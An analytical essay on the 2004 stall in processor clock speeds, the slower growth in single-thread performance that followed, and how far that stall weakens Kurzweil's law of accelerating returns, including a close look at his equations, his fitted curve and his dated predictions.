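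Five days after the cancellation, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, knelt at a conference in Orlando and asked an audience of several thousand technology professionals to forgive the company. According to *People Watch* (Millison, 2004), he also acknowledged for the first time that Intel was moving to chips with two processors to avoid the power problem. *Intel CEO* (Pallatto, 2004) reports that he said transistors could run faster and faster, but "that just eats up more power". He told Gibson (2004, *Intels Barrett*) that people at Intel called the change "the right-hand turn".

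Barrett added that Moore's law would last another ten to fifteen years. This was a reasonable forecast about the number of transistors. But Pallatto's article gives the popular eighteen-month version of the law, which depends on the rising clock speeds that Intel had just given up.

Intel presented the cancellation as a choice. Another spokesman, George Alfs, said in Singer's *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans* (2004) that the company could make a 4-gigahertz Pentium but would need more resources to make it in high volume. Jeff Austin, a marketing manager, said much the same in Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*, but unnamed sources told the site that the chip also had manufacturing problems.

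The physics supports a good part of Intel's account, although the company had an incentive to present a failure as a decision. On a given chip, a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and power rises with both the clock speed and the square of the voltage. If voltage and clock speed rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of the clock speed. Going from 3.8 to 4 gigahertz, an increase of about 5 percent, would then have taken about 17 percent more power. The National Research Council's 2011 report likewise attributed the stall mainly to power, which had reached a level that made faster clocks economically questionable. It noted IBM's 4.7-gigahertz Power6 processor as a possible exception. So 3.8 gigahertz was roughly the point where extra speed no longer justified the extra heat, rather than a physical maximum.

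Leakage affects every company that uses silicon, but Intel's design brought the trouble on early. The Pentium 4 relied heavily on a fast clock, and Tom's Hardware noted that AMD's Athlon 64 processors, running at only 2.4 to 2.6 gigahertz, beat Intel's chips in many benchmarks. A better design could have delayed the trouble by perhaps a few years. AMD said it would keep scaling its processors for the foreseeable future, but the record of each year's fastest processors shows no company returning to the earlier rate of increase.

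### The clock-speed trend extended to 2026

In *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Gruener described the cancellation as the end, for now, of a 25-year run of rising clock speeds. Intel's 8088 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1979, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Clock speed had grown 760-fold, or about 9.6 doublings, which is an average of one doubling every 2.6 years.

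Someone who drew that line on a logarithmic chart in 2004 and extended it by 22 years would have added another 8.4 doublings. The forecast for 2026 would have been

3.8 gigahertz × 2^8.4 ≈ 1,300 gigahertz.

The same line gives about 450 gigahertz for 2022. The fastest Intel processor in the textbook's chart for that year had a standard clock of 3.2 gigahertz, the same as the chart's entry for 2003, and could reach 5.1 gigahertz in short bursts. The fastest desktop chips since then have reached about 6 gigahertz in bursts, less than half a percent of the forecast for 2026.

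The forecast depends heavily on the first year of data used. Clock speeds grew by almost 40 percent a year between 1986 and 2003, faster than over the whole period since 1979. A forecaster who used only those years and started from 3.2 gigahertz in 2003 would have predicted about 7,000 gigahertz for 2026. Both forecasts would have been based on at least 17 years of steady growth and too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

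Signal delay was a second obstacle to staying on that line. At 1,300 gigahertz, light travels less than a quarter of a millimeter in one clock cycle, so even a signal moving at that speed would need over a hundred cycles to cross a processor 2.5 centimeters wide. Signals in a chip's wires are slower than light, and shrinking the wires does little to speed them up. Dennard's group had calculated in 1974 that when a wire is shrunk by a factor of k, its resistance rises by k, which cancels the fall in its capacitance, so the wire responds no faster than before. Even if engineers had solved the heat problem, they would still have had to redesign processors completely to keep clock speeds rising, probably well before 2026.

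### Slower growth in single-thread performance

Single-thread performance kept growing after clock speeds stalled, though much more slowly. The textbook's figures come from the SPEC integer benchmarks, a set of standard test programs, and cover the fastest processors available each year.

| Period | Performance growth per year | Doubling time | Clock-speed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Almost 40% |
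| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | About 0% |
| 2011–2015 | Under 12% | Over 6 years | About 0% (2% in bursts) |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8 years | About 0% (2% in bursts) |

At the rates after 2003, processor performance grew about 15-fold in nineteen years. If it had kept growing at the old rate of 52 percent a year, it would have grown about 2,900-fold, and processors in 2022 would have been nearly 200 times faster than they were.

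Even 15 is probably too high for a program that cannot be split among processors. Hennessy and colleagues caution that the highest scores since 2007 have come from machines whose compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions, automatically divided some of the work among several processors. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) collected other, widely varying estimates from the years after the stall. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19 percent a year but put the actual figure closer to 5 percent, while a graph from Chuck Moore of AMD implied that single-thread performance had recently started to fall. The article suggests that both estimates are a little low and checks them against the SPEC results.

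The textbook's latest figure of 9 percent is higher than the 3 to 4 percent in the Simon Fraser University slides. Both are far below the 52 percent growth that chip designers were used to in the 1990s.

The slowdown may also have started before the stall. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, cites a study of a wider range of computers, in which performance grew 50 percent a year from 1985 to 1996 and 41 percent a year from 1996 to 2004. He attributes the end of fast growth to limits on power and on how many of a program's instructions can run at the same time. Because of the second limit, increasingly complex designs for finding such instructions brought smaller and smaller gains.

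Before 2003, most performance growth came from rising clock speeds. If clocks rose by 40 percent a year and performance by 52 percent, everything else, including better designs and better compilers, contributed only about 9 percent a year. After 2003, everything else had to supply nearly all of the growth.

Once Intel stopped pursuing higher clock speeds, it could return to designs that did more work per cycle. Barrett said at the time that the company would build on its Pentium M laptop processor because it used power far more efficiently. This change may partly explain why performance grew by 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011 without faster clocks. A company gets this kind of gain only once, when it abandons an inefficient design.

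Larger caches also helped. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that reduces how often the processor has to wait for the computer's slower main memory. Intel's first response to cancelling the 4-gigahertz chip was to double the Pentium 4's main cache from one megabyte to two. Better compilers helped a little too. Larus cites an estimate that compiler improvements make programs about 4 percent faster each year, which doubles their speed every 18 years.

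Clock speeds rose a little again through Turbo mode, which Intel introduced in 2008. It lets a chip run faster than its standard speed until it gets too warm. When a program uses only one of the chip's processors, the chip can switch off the others and use their share of the power for that one. Until 2016, Turbo mode added about 10 percent to the standard clock speed of the fastest chips, and since then it has added 30 to 80 percent. The rise from 3.2 gigahertz in 2003 to bursts of 5.1 gigahertz in 2022 is a factor of 1.6, which accounts for only a small part of the fifteenfold gain.

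### Transistor counts after 2005

Transistors kept getting smaller after clock speeds stalled, and the number on a chip kept growing exponentially. Larus compares Intel's 8080 processor of 1974, which had 4,500 transistors, with its Core 2 Duo of July 2006, which had 291 million. An Intel processor from 2010 had 1.17 billion, and Apple's M2, from 2022, had 20 billion. From 2006 to 2022 the count rose about 69-fold, doubling every 2.6 years. By coincidence, clock speed had doubled at the same rate before it stalled. At Moore's two-year pace, the transistor count would have reached about 75 billion by 2022. The comparison is rough, because the M2 also contains a GPU and other circuits that the Core 2 Duo lacked.

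The number of transistors on a chip rose almost seventyfold after Dennard scaling had failed, while the power that air cooling could remove rose much less. This may seem odd, because Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors must eventually melt.

According to the power formula, each generation still multiplies power per unit of area by about 1.4 if voltage and clock speed stay constant. Designers can cancel this increase by reducing a, the fraction of the circuits that switch in each cycle. Modern chips stop the clock in idle parts and cut off power to some of them entirely to prevent leakage. Caches use many transistors, but only a few switch at once. Hennessy and colleagues point out that designers can now easily put more transistors on a chip than it could safely run at the same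 time. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

The argument in Shape of Code therefore holds for chips that run all their transistors at full speed. Moore's law never required that, and it could continue for years after Dennard scaling ended because designers left more and more of each chip idle. But each new transistor was less useful than before, because clock speeds had stopped rising and there often wasn't enough power to use it all the time.

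## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its mathematics

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's law would "die a dignified death" no later than 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. That date is within the range that Moore gave in 2005 and 2007. But Moore doubted that anything could replace silicon quickly, while Kurzweil expected computing to keep getting cheaper at an increasing rate.

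### Better tools, S-curves and a sixth paradigm

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technological progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to make the next. The first computer designers worked on paper and assembled their machines by hand, but later designers could leave many of the details to software. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks accelerated for the same reason. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, but the main animal body plans took only tens of millions.

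A single technology cannot improve forever, and Kurzweil's law does not require it to. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) says that each paradigm, his term for a basic method of computing, follows an S-curve. It grows slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off near its limit. As it levels off, research money moves to a successor, which usually has a small market already. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors were selling well in portable radios.

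Kurzweil counts five computing paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, from vacuum tubes, from separate transistors and from integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. To compare all five, he uses price-performance, as Hans Moravec did, and measures it in calculations per second per $1,000.

Kurzweil thought the sixth paradigm was obvious. Chips are flat, but the brain packs a huge number of connections between neurons into three dimensions, all working at once. This makes up for the slowness of each connection, which by his estimate performs only about 200 calculations a second, ten million times slower than the electronics of 2001. He expected computers to do the same, and listed three-dimensional silicon chips, carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the candidates.

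In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) considered nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon about ten atoms across, the most promising technology. He expected nanotube circuits to run at terahertz speeds, or trillions of cycles a second. Clock speeds would have reached about that level in 2026 if the old trend had continued. Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that a nanotube circuit would be on sale the following year.

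A series of S-curves adds up to a steady exponential only if each new technology arrives on time and improves enough on the last, and nothing about an S-curve guarantees either. Kurzweil's evidence is that computing had already changed paradigms four times without slowing. Whether it did so a fifth time has to be judged from the record after 2005.

Kurzweil also had an answer to Moore's rule that no exponential is forever. The usual example of an exponential that ends is a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, which multiplies until it runs out of food and space. Kurzweil argued that technology draws on its own improving tools and on human ingenuity in a changing market, which have no such near limit. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but in his models computing does not come near that limit this century.

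### From an exponential to a double exponential

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He makes two assumptions about them:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. According to the second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers to design the next ones. (The c's are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W changes.) Combining the two gives

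dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). V also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil calls this result a "regular Moore's Law".

In Kurzweil's data, the time it took computing per dollar to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the end of the century. To explain this acceleration, he added a variable, N, for the amount of money spent on computing. As computers get cheaper, people find more uses for them and spend more on improving them. The industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

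Suppose that spending grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times computing power. Then

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W.

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

W = A × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)],

where A depends on the starting value. This is a double exponential.

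The 2001 essay sets up this model correctly and then prints the wrong solution. Apart from a constant in front, its formula has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so

(a^(bt))^(ct) = a^(bct²).

The exponent grows only with the square of time, so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than by a fixed percentage, as it would in a double exponential. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 over the first few decades, it would rise to 3 and then 4 over the next two periods of the same length, whereas in a double exponential it would rise to 4 and then 8. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of progress in small arms, treats the two as separate models, calling the first the "quadratic exponential" and crediting the double exponential to Kurzweil.

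*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, reworks the model with differential equations and reaches the right solution. Kurzweil thanks Paul Linsay in the book for a thorough review of its mathematics, which may be how the mistake came to light. Kurzweil's dates do not depend on the faulty formula, because he took them from a separate curve that really is a double exponential.

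### How fragile the result is

Small changes to the assumptions produce very different forecasts. Two years before Kurzweil's essay, Moravec (1999) tried out equations with the same two quantities in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He first assumed that innovations multiply one another's effects, so that V = e^W. If computers do all the work of adding knowledge, V then reaches infinity at a definite date, a mathematical singularity. He decided this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Setting V = W gave an ordinary exponential, but with V = W² the singularity returned.

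Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found how narrow the middle ground is. Take the equation

dx/dt = x^p.

If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is slightly above 1, x becomes infinite at a finite time, though that time is far off when p is close to 1. If p is below 1, growth eventually falls behind any exponential. With p = 0.5, for example, x eventually grows roughly as the square of time. Kurzweil's simplest model has p = 1 because he assumed computing power is exactly proportional to knowledge. He called this assumption conservative, arguing that innovations actually multiply, but it is optimistic if new ideas get harder to find or to use.

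In his appendix, Kurzweil works out the explosive case, in which knowledge becomes infinite. He rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data looked like a double exponential. In his account, growth always stays finite and only looks like a break in history to people who cannot keep up with it.

Kurzweil argues that people spend more on computing because it gets cheaper, but his equation has spending grow on a fixed schedule regardless of price. If the equation included this feedback, so that spending (N) rose even weakly with computing power (V), the exponent p would be above 1 and the model would reach infinity in a finite time instead of growing double-exponentially.

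The model is also inconsistent with Kurzweil's own spending figures. It makes the growth rate of computing proportional to spending, N. On the curve he fitted to real machines, the growth rate rises about 1.2 percent a year, so N should too. But in his 2007 talk, Kurzweil said that information technology had grown 18 percent a year in constant dollars for 45 years, which is about a 1,700-fold increase. If computing per dollar was doubling every two years at the start of that period, the model implies that it was doubling every ten hours by 2007.

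Total spending on information technology may not be exactly what Kurzweil meant by N, but a better definition is unlikely to close a gap that large. To reconcile the two figures, doubling spending would have to raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent, rather than the 100 percent in his model. Extra spending evidently accelerated growth much less than he assumed.

The appendix offers a second derivation that does without spending. It adds a network effect, in which the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log(n), and arrives at

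dW/dt = W + W ln W.

This also leads to a double exponential. The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^t), which differs only by a constant factor from the correct one, exp(e^t − 1), already given in Moravec's 2003 note. The equation avoids the problem with spending, but Kurzweil justifies the extra term by the internet's value to its users, which is not closely related to how fast engineers learn to build computers.

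These equations show how growth could accelerate, but they have no terms for paradigms, atoms or heat. They therefore cannot predict whether a sixth paradigm will arrive in time, so the case for acceleration has to come from the data.

### The fitted curve

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart and saw the line bend upward. The formula that he says matches the century's data is

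calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, which means one calculation every 100,000 seconds (a little over a day). In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second.

The doubling time follows from the slope. Since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, the exponent rises each year by

6 × (ln 3.4)/100 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) ≈ 0.0734 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100).

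A doubling adds 0.301 to the exponent, because 10^0.301 = 2. Dividing 0.301 by the yearly rise gives

doubling time ≈ 4.1 ÷ 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) years.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil wrote in his essay that computing per dollar was doubling every year by 2001, but his formula does not reach a one-year doubling time until 2015. In a talk published as Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, he put the doubling time at less than a year. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, reissued his 2004 summary for the book's fifteenth anniversary and still described price-performance as "now doubling about once a year". Growth is very fast if the doubling time stays at one year for sixteen years, but it is not accelerating.

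On the curve, the growth rate itself takes about 57 years to double. Kurzweil's claim about technology in general is much bolder: the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which is why he says the twenty-first century will see 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This claim depends on judgments about what counts as a major advance, which are much harder to check than calculations per dollar. He supports those judgments with fifteen lists of key events in the history of life and technology.

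Other researchers have found acceleration in the long record. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six datasets, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the researchers could reject a constant doubling time but not a shrinking one. This is good evidence that growth sped up over the period as a whole but, like the bend in Moravec's chart, weaker evidence for a double exponential in particular. The researchers also asked whether such trends could last.

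The early data are also shaky. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, also found that progress was accelerating, but put the doubling time before transistors, from 1890 to 1960, at seven years. At that pace, computing per dollar would have improved about 380-fold between 1900 and 1960, whereas Kurzweil's curve shows an improvement of about three million-fold. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists Moravec's data among the sources for the chart in Kurzweil's book, so Moravec's chart is not an independent check on Kurzweil's.

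### The dated predictions

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. That comes to 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He multiplied this by ten billion people to get the capacity of the human race, 2 × 10^26. The 2001 essay then gives four dates:

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
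|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

All four come from the fitted curve, but other dates in the same essay do not quite match it. In the main text, personal computers match a brain by around 2020, when on the curve they have about an eighteenth of the necessary power. The text also predicts that $1,000 of computing will match a thousand brains by 2030, two years earlier than on the curve. These differences are small by the standards of such forecasts.

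The 2005 appendix halved the estimate of the brain's capacity to 10^16 calculations per second but kept the date of 2023. Both estimates fit that date, since the curve passes 10^16 at the end of 2022 and 2 × 10^16 late in 2023. In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil gave a range from 10^14 to 10^16, and the appendix mentions 10^19 for a simulation that reproduces every neuron and connection in detail. These estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but on the curve their dates are only about fifteen years apart, from about 2017 to 2031.

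Kurzweil thought that human-level machine intelligence would require software as well as hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected supercomputers to match the human brain's computing power by 2010 and personal computers to match it by 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that could pass the Turing test, by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by the end of that decade.

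In the essay, Kurzweil bases the 2023 prediction and his other figures from 2000 onward on "neural net connection calculations", the simple operations needed to imitate connections between neurons. He expected these to cost at least 100 times less than a Pentium processor's ordinary calculations, particularly on chips that combined digital and analog circuits. The appendix reprints the curve without stating this assumption.

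Kurzweil pointed out that a factor of 100 corresponds to about six years on the curve. Ordinary computing that was 100 times as expensive would reach the capacity of a brain around 2029. Comparing general-purpose processors with the curve after 2000 therefore holds him to a stricter forecast than he made. But the qualification also makes the forecast harder to test. The formula has no jump at 2000, where the kind of calculation changes, so the prediction could be wrong by a factor of 100 for ordinary computing and still count as a success on his terms.

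### Three claims of different strength

People who argue about the law of accelerating returns often have different claims in mind. The weakest is that computing will keep getting cheaper after Moore's law ends, at whatever pace. A stronger claim is that it will keep improving exponentially at the old rate. Kurzweil's full claim is that the rate itself will keep rising. Evidence for the weakest claim, such as a new chip that is cheaper to run than the last one, does little to support the other two.

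The table shows how long each version would take to reach his targets, starting from the curve's value for 2000. The "old rate" could mean the twentieth-century average, which on his curve is a doubling every 2.1 years, or the faster rate at the end of the century.

| Claim | Doubling time | Years after 2000 until $1,000 buys one brain | Years after 2000 until $1,000 buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
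| Growth continues | Any | Unknown | Unknown |
| Exponential at the century's average rate | 2.1 years | 48 | 117 |
| Exponential at the rate of 2000 | 1.2 years | 28 | 68 |
| The rate itself rises | 1.2 years, then shorter | 24 | 49 |

Kurzweil's date for computers to match a single human brain depends little on the growth rate continuing to rise. If growth stayed at its 2000 rate, the date would slip by only four years, but if growth fell back to the century's average, it would slip by more than twenty. His later dates depend more on a rising rate. Without one, the date for matching the computing power of all human brains moves from 2049 to 2068.

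Even the exact form of the acceleration matters by then. A curve with the faulty t² exponent, drawn through the same values for 1900, 1950 and 2000, stays within a factor of about 1.5 of Kurzweil's for the whole twentieth century, so no one could tell the two apart using data as rough as his. Yet the t² curve reaches the capacity of one human brain in 2027 and of all human brains in 2060, the latter eleven years after Kurzweil's date.

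The end of Moore's law would not refute any of the three claims, since Kurzweil had predicted it. A halt in clock speeds is a bigger problem for him. He explained the yearly doubling of the 1990s by saying that every two years chips had twice as many transistors and also ran twice as fast, for a fourfold gain. From 2005 clock speeds were no longer doubling, so even the middle claim could hold only if an equal gain came from something else.

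## What the clock-speed stall does and does not refute

A critic of Kurzweil can turn the halt in clock speeds into an argument against singularity forecasts in general:

1. The forecasts need computing to keep improving at its old rate or faster.
2. Rising clock speeds supplied a large part of the improvement.
3. Clock speeds stopped rising in 2004–2005.
4. Unless something else made up the loss, the forecasts have therefore lost support.

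Nobody disputes the stall. Whether it refutes a forecast of accelerating returns depends on how much of the growth in computing power came from clock speed, and on whether the forecast requires fast processors or just many cheap ones.

### Who argued from the stall

Very few people have made this argument in print. Most critics who mention hardware cite the coming end of Moore's law, and the stall comes up mainly in blog comments.

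The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005) in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, overlooked the stall. He saw no noticeable slowdown in computing and assumed that chip speed would keep doubling every two years. Intel had cancelled its 4-gigahertz chip eleven months earlier. Two readers corrected him within hours. One pointed out that Intel's fastest processor, the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4, was almost a year old and only 26 percent faster than the chip of two years before. (At the old rate of almost 40 percent a year, it would have been nearly twice as fast.) The other saw the move to multicore processors as an early sign that Moore's law would end, although transistor counts kept growing exponentially for years.

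Quiggin repeated his statement eight days later in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). There he expressed doubt about hardware because transistors would have to be smaller than atoms within 15 years.

A reader of the economics site Econlib (2010) listed "computers going core instead of MHz" among several signs that progress was becoming linear. The novelist William Hertling (2013), in *recent rate of computer processing growth*, reports that several fellow writers said processors were no longer improving as fast. Their chart showed instructions per second for each unit of clock speed, which measures work done per cycle rather than clock speed. Hertling agreed that a real end to exponential growth would upset many predictions, including those about human-level AI. But he found that instructions per second had grown by 19 percent a year from 1972 to 1985 and by 43 percent a year from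 1985 to 1996. Growth had sped up after a slower period before, so a slowdown alone didn't prove that growth was over.

Better-known skeptics argued from the limit that the size of atoms sets on shrinking transistors. The physicist Michio Kaku, whom Cannon (2011) quotes in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*, expected Moore's law to slow and perhaps stop around 2020–2025, after which nobody could reliably calculate the speed of computers. Markoff's *When Is the Singularity?* (2016) presents the approaching limit on transistors as "further evidence that there will be no quick path to thinking machines". His other evidence is that biologists had no good model of intelligence to copy and that AI researchers had been promising too much since the 1950s, and he does not mention clock speed.

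In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects more broadly that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere. Rodney Brooks explains the stall well in his 2017 essay on the end of Moore's law but doesn't apply it to the singularity.

The argument from the stall is therefore mostly a reconstruction. It is still worth testing because it has one advantage over the argument from atoms. The stall had already happened, while the end of Moore's law was a forecast that Kurzweil accepted and had an answer to.

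### Clock speed's share of the growth

Kurzweil supplied figures for a test in his 2003 reply to Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had disputed the claims of exponential growth in computing. He calculated the cost of a transistor cycle, meaning one transistor running for one tick of the clock. This cost falls when transistors get cheaper and when clocks get faster. Between 1968 and 2002, the price of a transistor halved about 22 times and clock speed doubled about 10 times, so the cost of a transistor cycle halved about 32 times.

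| Source of growth | Doublings, 1968–2002 | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper transistors and faster clocks | 32 | About 13 months | About 460,000 times | 21 years |
| Cheaper transistors alone | 22 | About 19 months | About 8,000 times | 31 years |

Clock speed thus accounted for a little under a third of the doublings. Without it, a dollar would buy, after twenty years, about one-sixtieth of what it would have bought under the old trend. But growth would still be exponential, at nearly the eighteen-month doubling pace that many people think of as Moore's law.

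In 2005, Kurzweil's fitted curve stood at about 50 billion calculations a second for $1,000, which is 18.6 doublings short of his 2001 estimate for a human brain. At one doubling every 19 months, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2034 instead of 2023, and that of all human brains in about 2085 instead of 2049.

The 34-year average favors Kurzweil's case, however. Kurzweil himself attributes half of the growth in the 1990s to faster clocks. Without that half, the doubling time would rise from one year to two, which would delay the $1,000 brain until about 2042.

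Counting transistor cycles also overstates useful work, because it counts every transistor on every tick whether or not it does anything. Even before the stall, users often gained less than the clock speed suggested. Robb Lutton, another commenter on John Q's post, had spent 13 years selling software that processed very large images for printers. He reported that the work got twice as fast about once a decade, because memory and disks held the processor back. Businesses like his had never got the full benefit of rising clock speeds, so they had less to lose when the rise ended.

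Critics are therefore right that clock speed was a large part of the improvement. On Kurzweil's own figures, exponential growth can continue without further speed gains, but his first date is delayed by one or two decades if nothing replaces them, and the growth rate can't keep rising steadily unless the replacement is larger than the loss.

### The chart on page 61

Kurzweil did make one forecast that depended directly on clock speed. Page 61 of *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, has a logarithmic chart of microprocessor clock speeds from 1976 to 2016. According to his website's list of sources for the chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, the points up to 1999 come from a study of computer prices and quality by three economists. Those for 2001 to 2016 come from the 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint plan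 by the chip industries of five regions.

In *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), Andrew Kahng, an engineer who chaired the roadmap's design group, reproduces the clock speeds from the roadmap's 2001 edition. The figure for 2016 is 28,751 megahertz, or almost 29 gigahertz. Updates in even years made only smaller changes, so the figures Kurzweil plotted were probably close to these.

| Year | Roadmap's clock speed | Intel's fast desktop chips | Roadmap ÷ Intel |
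|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.1 GHz | 3.2 GHz | 1.0 |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.1 |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.3 GHz | 3.5 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | About 4 GHz | About 7 |

The clock-speed forecast for 2016 was about seven times too high. It was nearly six times the speed of even IBM's mainframe processors, which ran at around 5 gigahertz. A year later, the fastest expensive desktop chips that Scaruffi (2018) could find for *Intelligence is not Artificial* ran at 4 and 4.3 gigahertz.

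The chart was already wrong when the book appeared, since the roadmap projected clock speeds above 5 gigahertz for 2005, which chips had not reached. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, call the chart's trend line "now known to be incorrect".

The roadmap's engineers forecast slower growth than the past trend implied. Extending the exponential trend between Intel's chips of 1979 and 2004 gives over 90 gigahertz for 2016. The roadmap had clock speeds doubling about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that. This forecast bends downward on a logarithmic chart, so clock speed would not have shown accelerating returns even if the forecast had come true.

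Kahng also warned in his slides that engineers were running out of ways to increase speed and save power. He listed "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node" among the assumptions about future processors (a node is a generation of manufacturing process). Even the slower forecast depended on the supply voltage of fast processors falling from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the engineers planned for each transistor to leak about a thousand times as much current for its width. In practice, voltages stopped falling at about one volt.

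Kurzweil also used the roadmap as a forecast, which was not quite its purpose. It was meant to tell suppliers of equipment and materials what chipmakers would need, and Kahng names the conflict between "requirement" and "prediction" as one of its standing tensions. ITRS (2001) describes its American predecessor as a roadmap of "requirements and possible solutions". Some of the requirements had no known solution, and the industry called these red bricks. A chart that joins the roadmap's figures to measured speeds makes the requirements look like measurements.

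Still, the mistake did limited damage to the forecast of machine intelligence. Kurzweil had published his dates in 2001, using a curve fitted to calculations per second per $1,000. A sevenfold shortfall in clock speed is 2.8 doublings, or about three years' progress at the rate he expected. The stall does refute the book's statement that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace", if it is read literally. As Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, Kurzweil can't have meant this literally, because he knew about the end of the clock-speed trend and discussed it elsewhere. But Muehlhauser kept meeting readers who had taken it that way.

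### The speed explosion

Some arguments for a singularity require faster machines, and adding more machines isn't enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made one such argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded a research institute on AI risk, gave a short version in 1996. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called it the "speed explosion" and distinguished it from the better-known intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last but need not be faster.

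Suppose that engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Then machines as capable as the engineers take over the work. After two years they have doubled the speed, and since they run on the new computers they now think twice as fast. The next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physical limits would intervene first, but the machines would have become enormously faster by then.

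If speed stops improving, each round takes as long as the one before and the series becomes 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which never converges. This looks like a clean refutation. It's less clean if speed merely improves more slowly. Single-thread performance was still growing by about 9 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. If a year of work makes the machines 9 percent faster, the total is

1 + 1/1.09 + 1/1.09² + … = 1.09/0.09 ≈ 12 years.

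Any steady percentage gives a finite total, so slow growth only postpones the explosion. The argument fails if the gains shrink toward zero, and the causes of the stall make that likely for a single processor. A 9 percent gain from better design at a constant clock speed can't repeat forever.

Another difficulty is unrelated to the stall. In the four-year version, the eleventh doubling takes about 17 hours, in which the machines must design a new chip, manufacture it and move onto it. Faster thinking does not make silicon crystals grow faster. This is a better version of Moore's objection about fingers and bodies because it identifies a step that physical processes would slow down.

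Clock speed is also a poor measure of how fast a machine thinks. By Kurzweil's estimate, each connection between neurons performs about 200 calculations a second. A 4-gigahertz processor completes 20 million cycles in the time one connection takes to do one calculation. Simulating a brain at its natural speed therefore requires enough processors to handle all the connections, not a faster clock. With a thousand times as many processors, the simulation could in principle run a thousand times faster than a person, and each processor would still have 20,000 cycles for each calculation.

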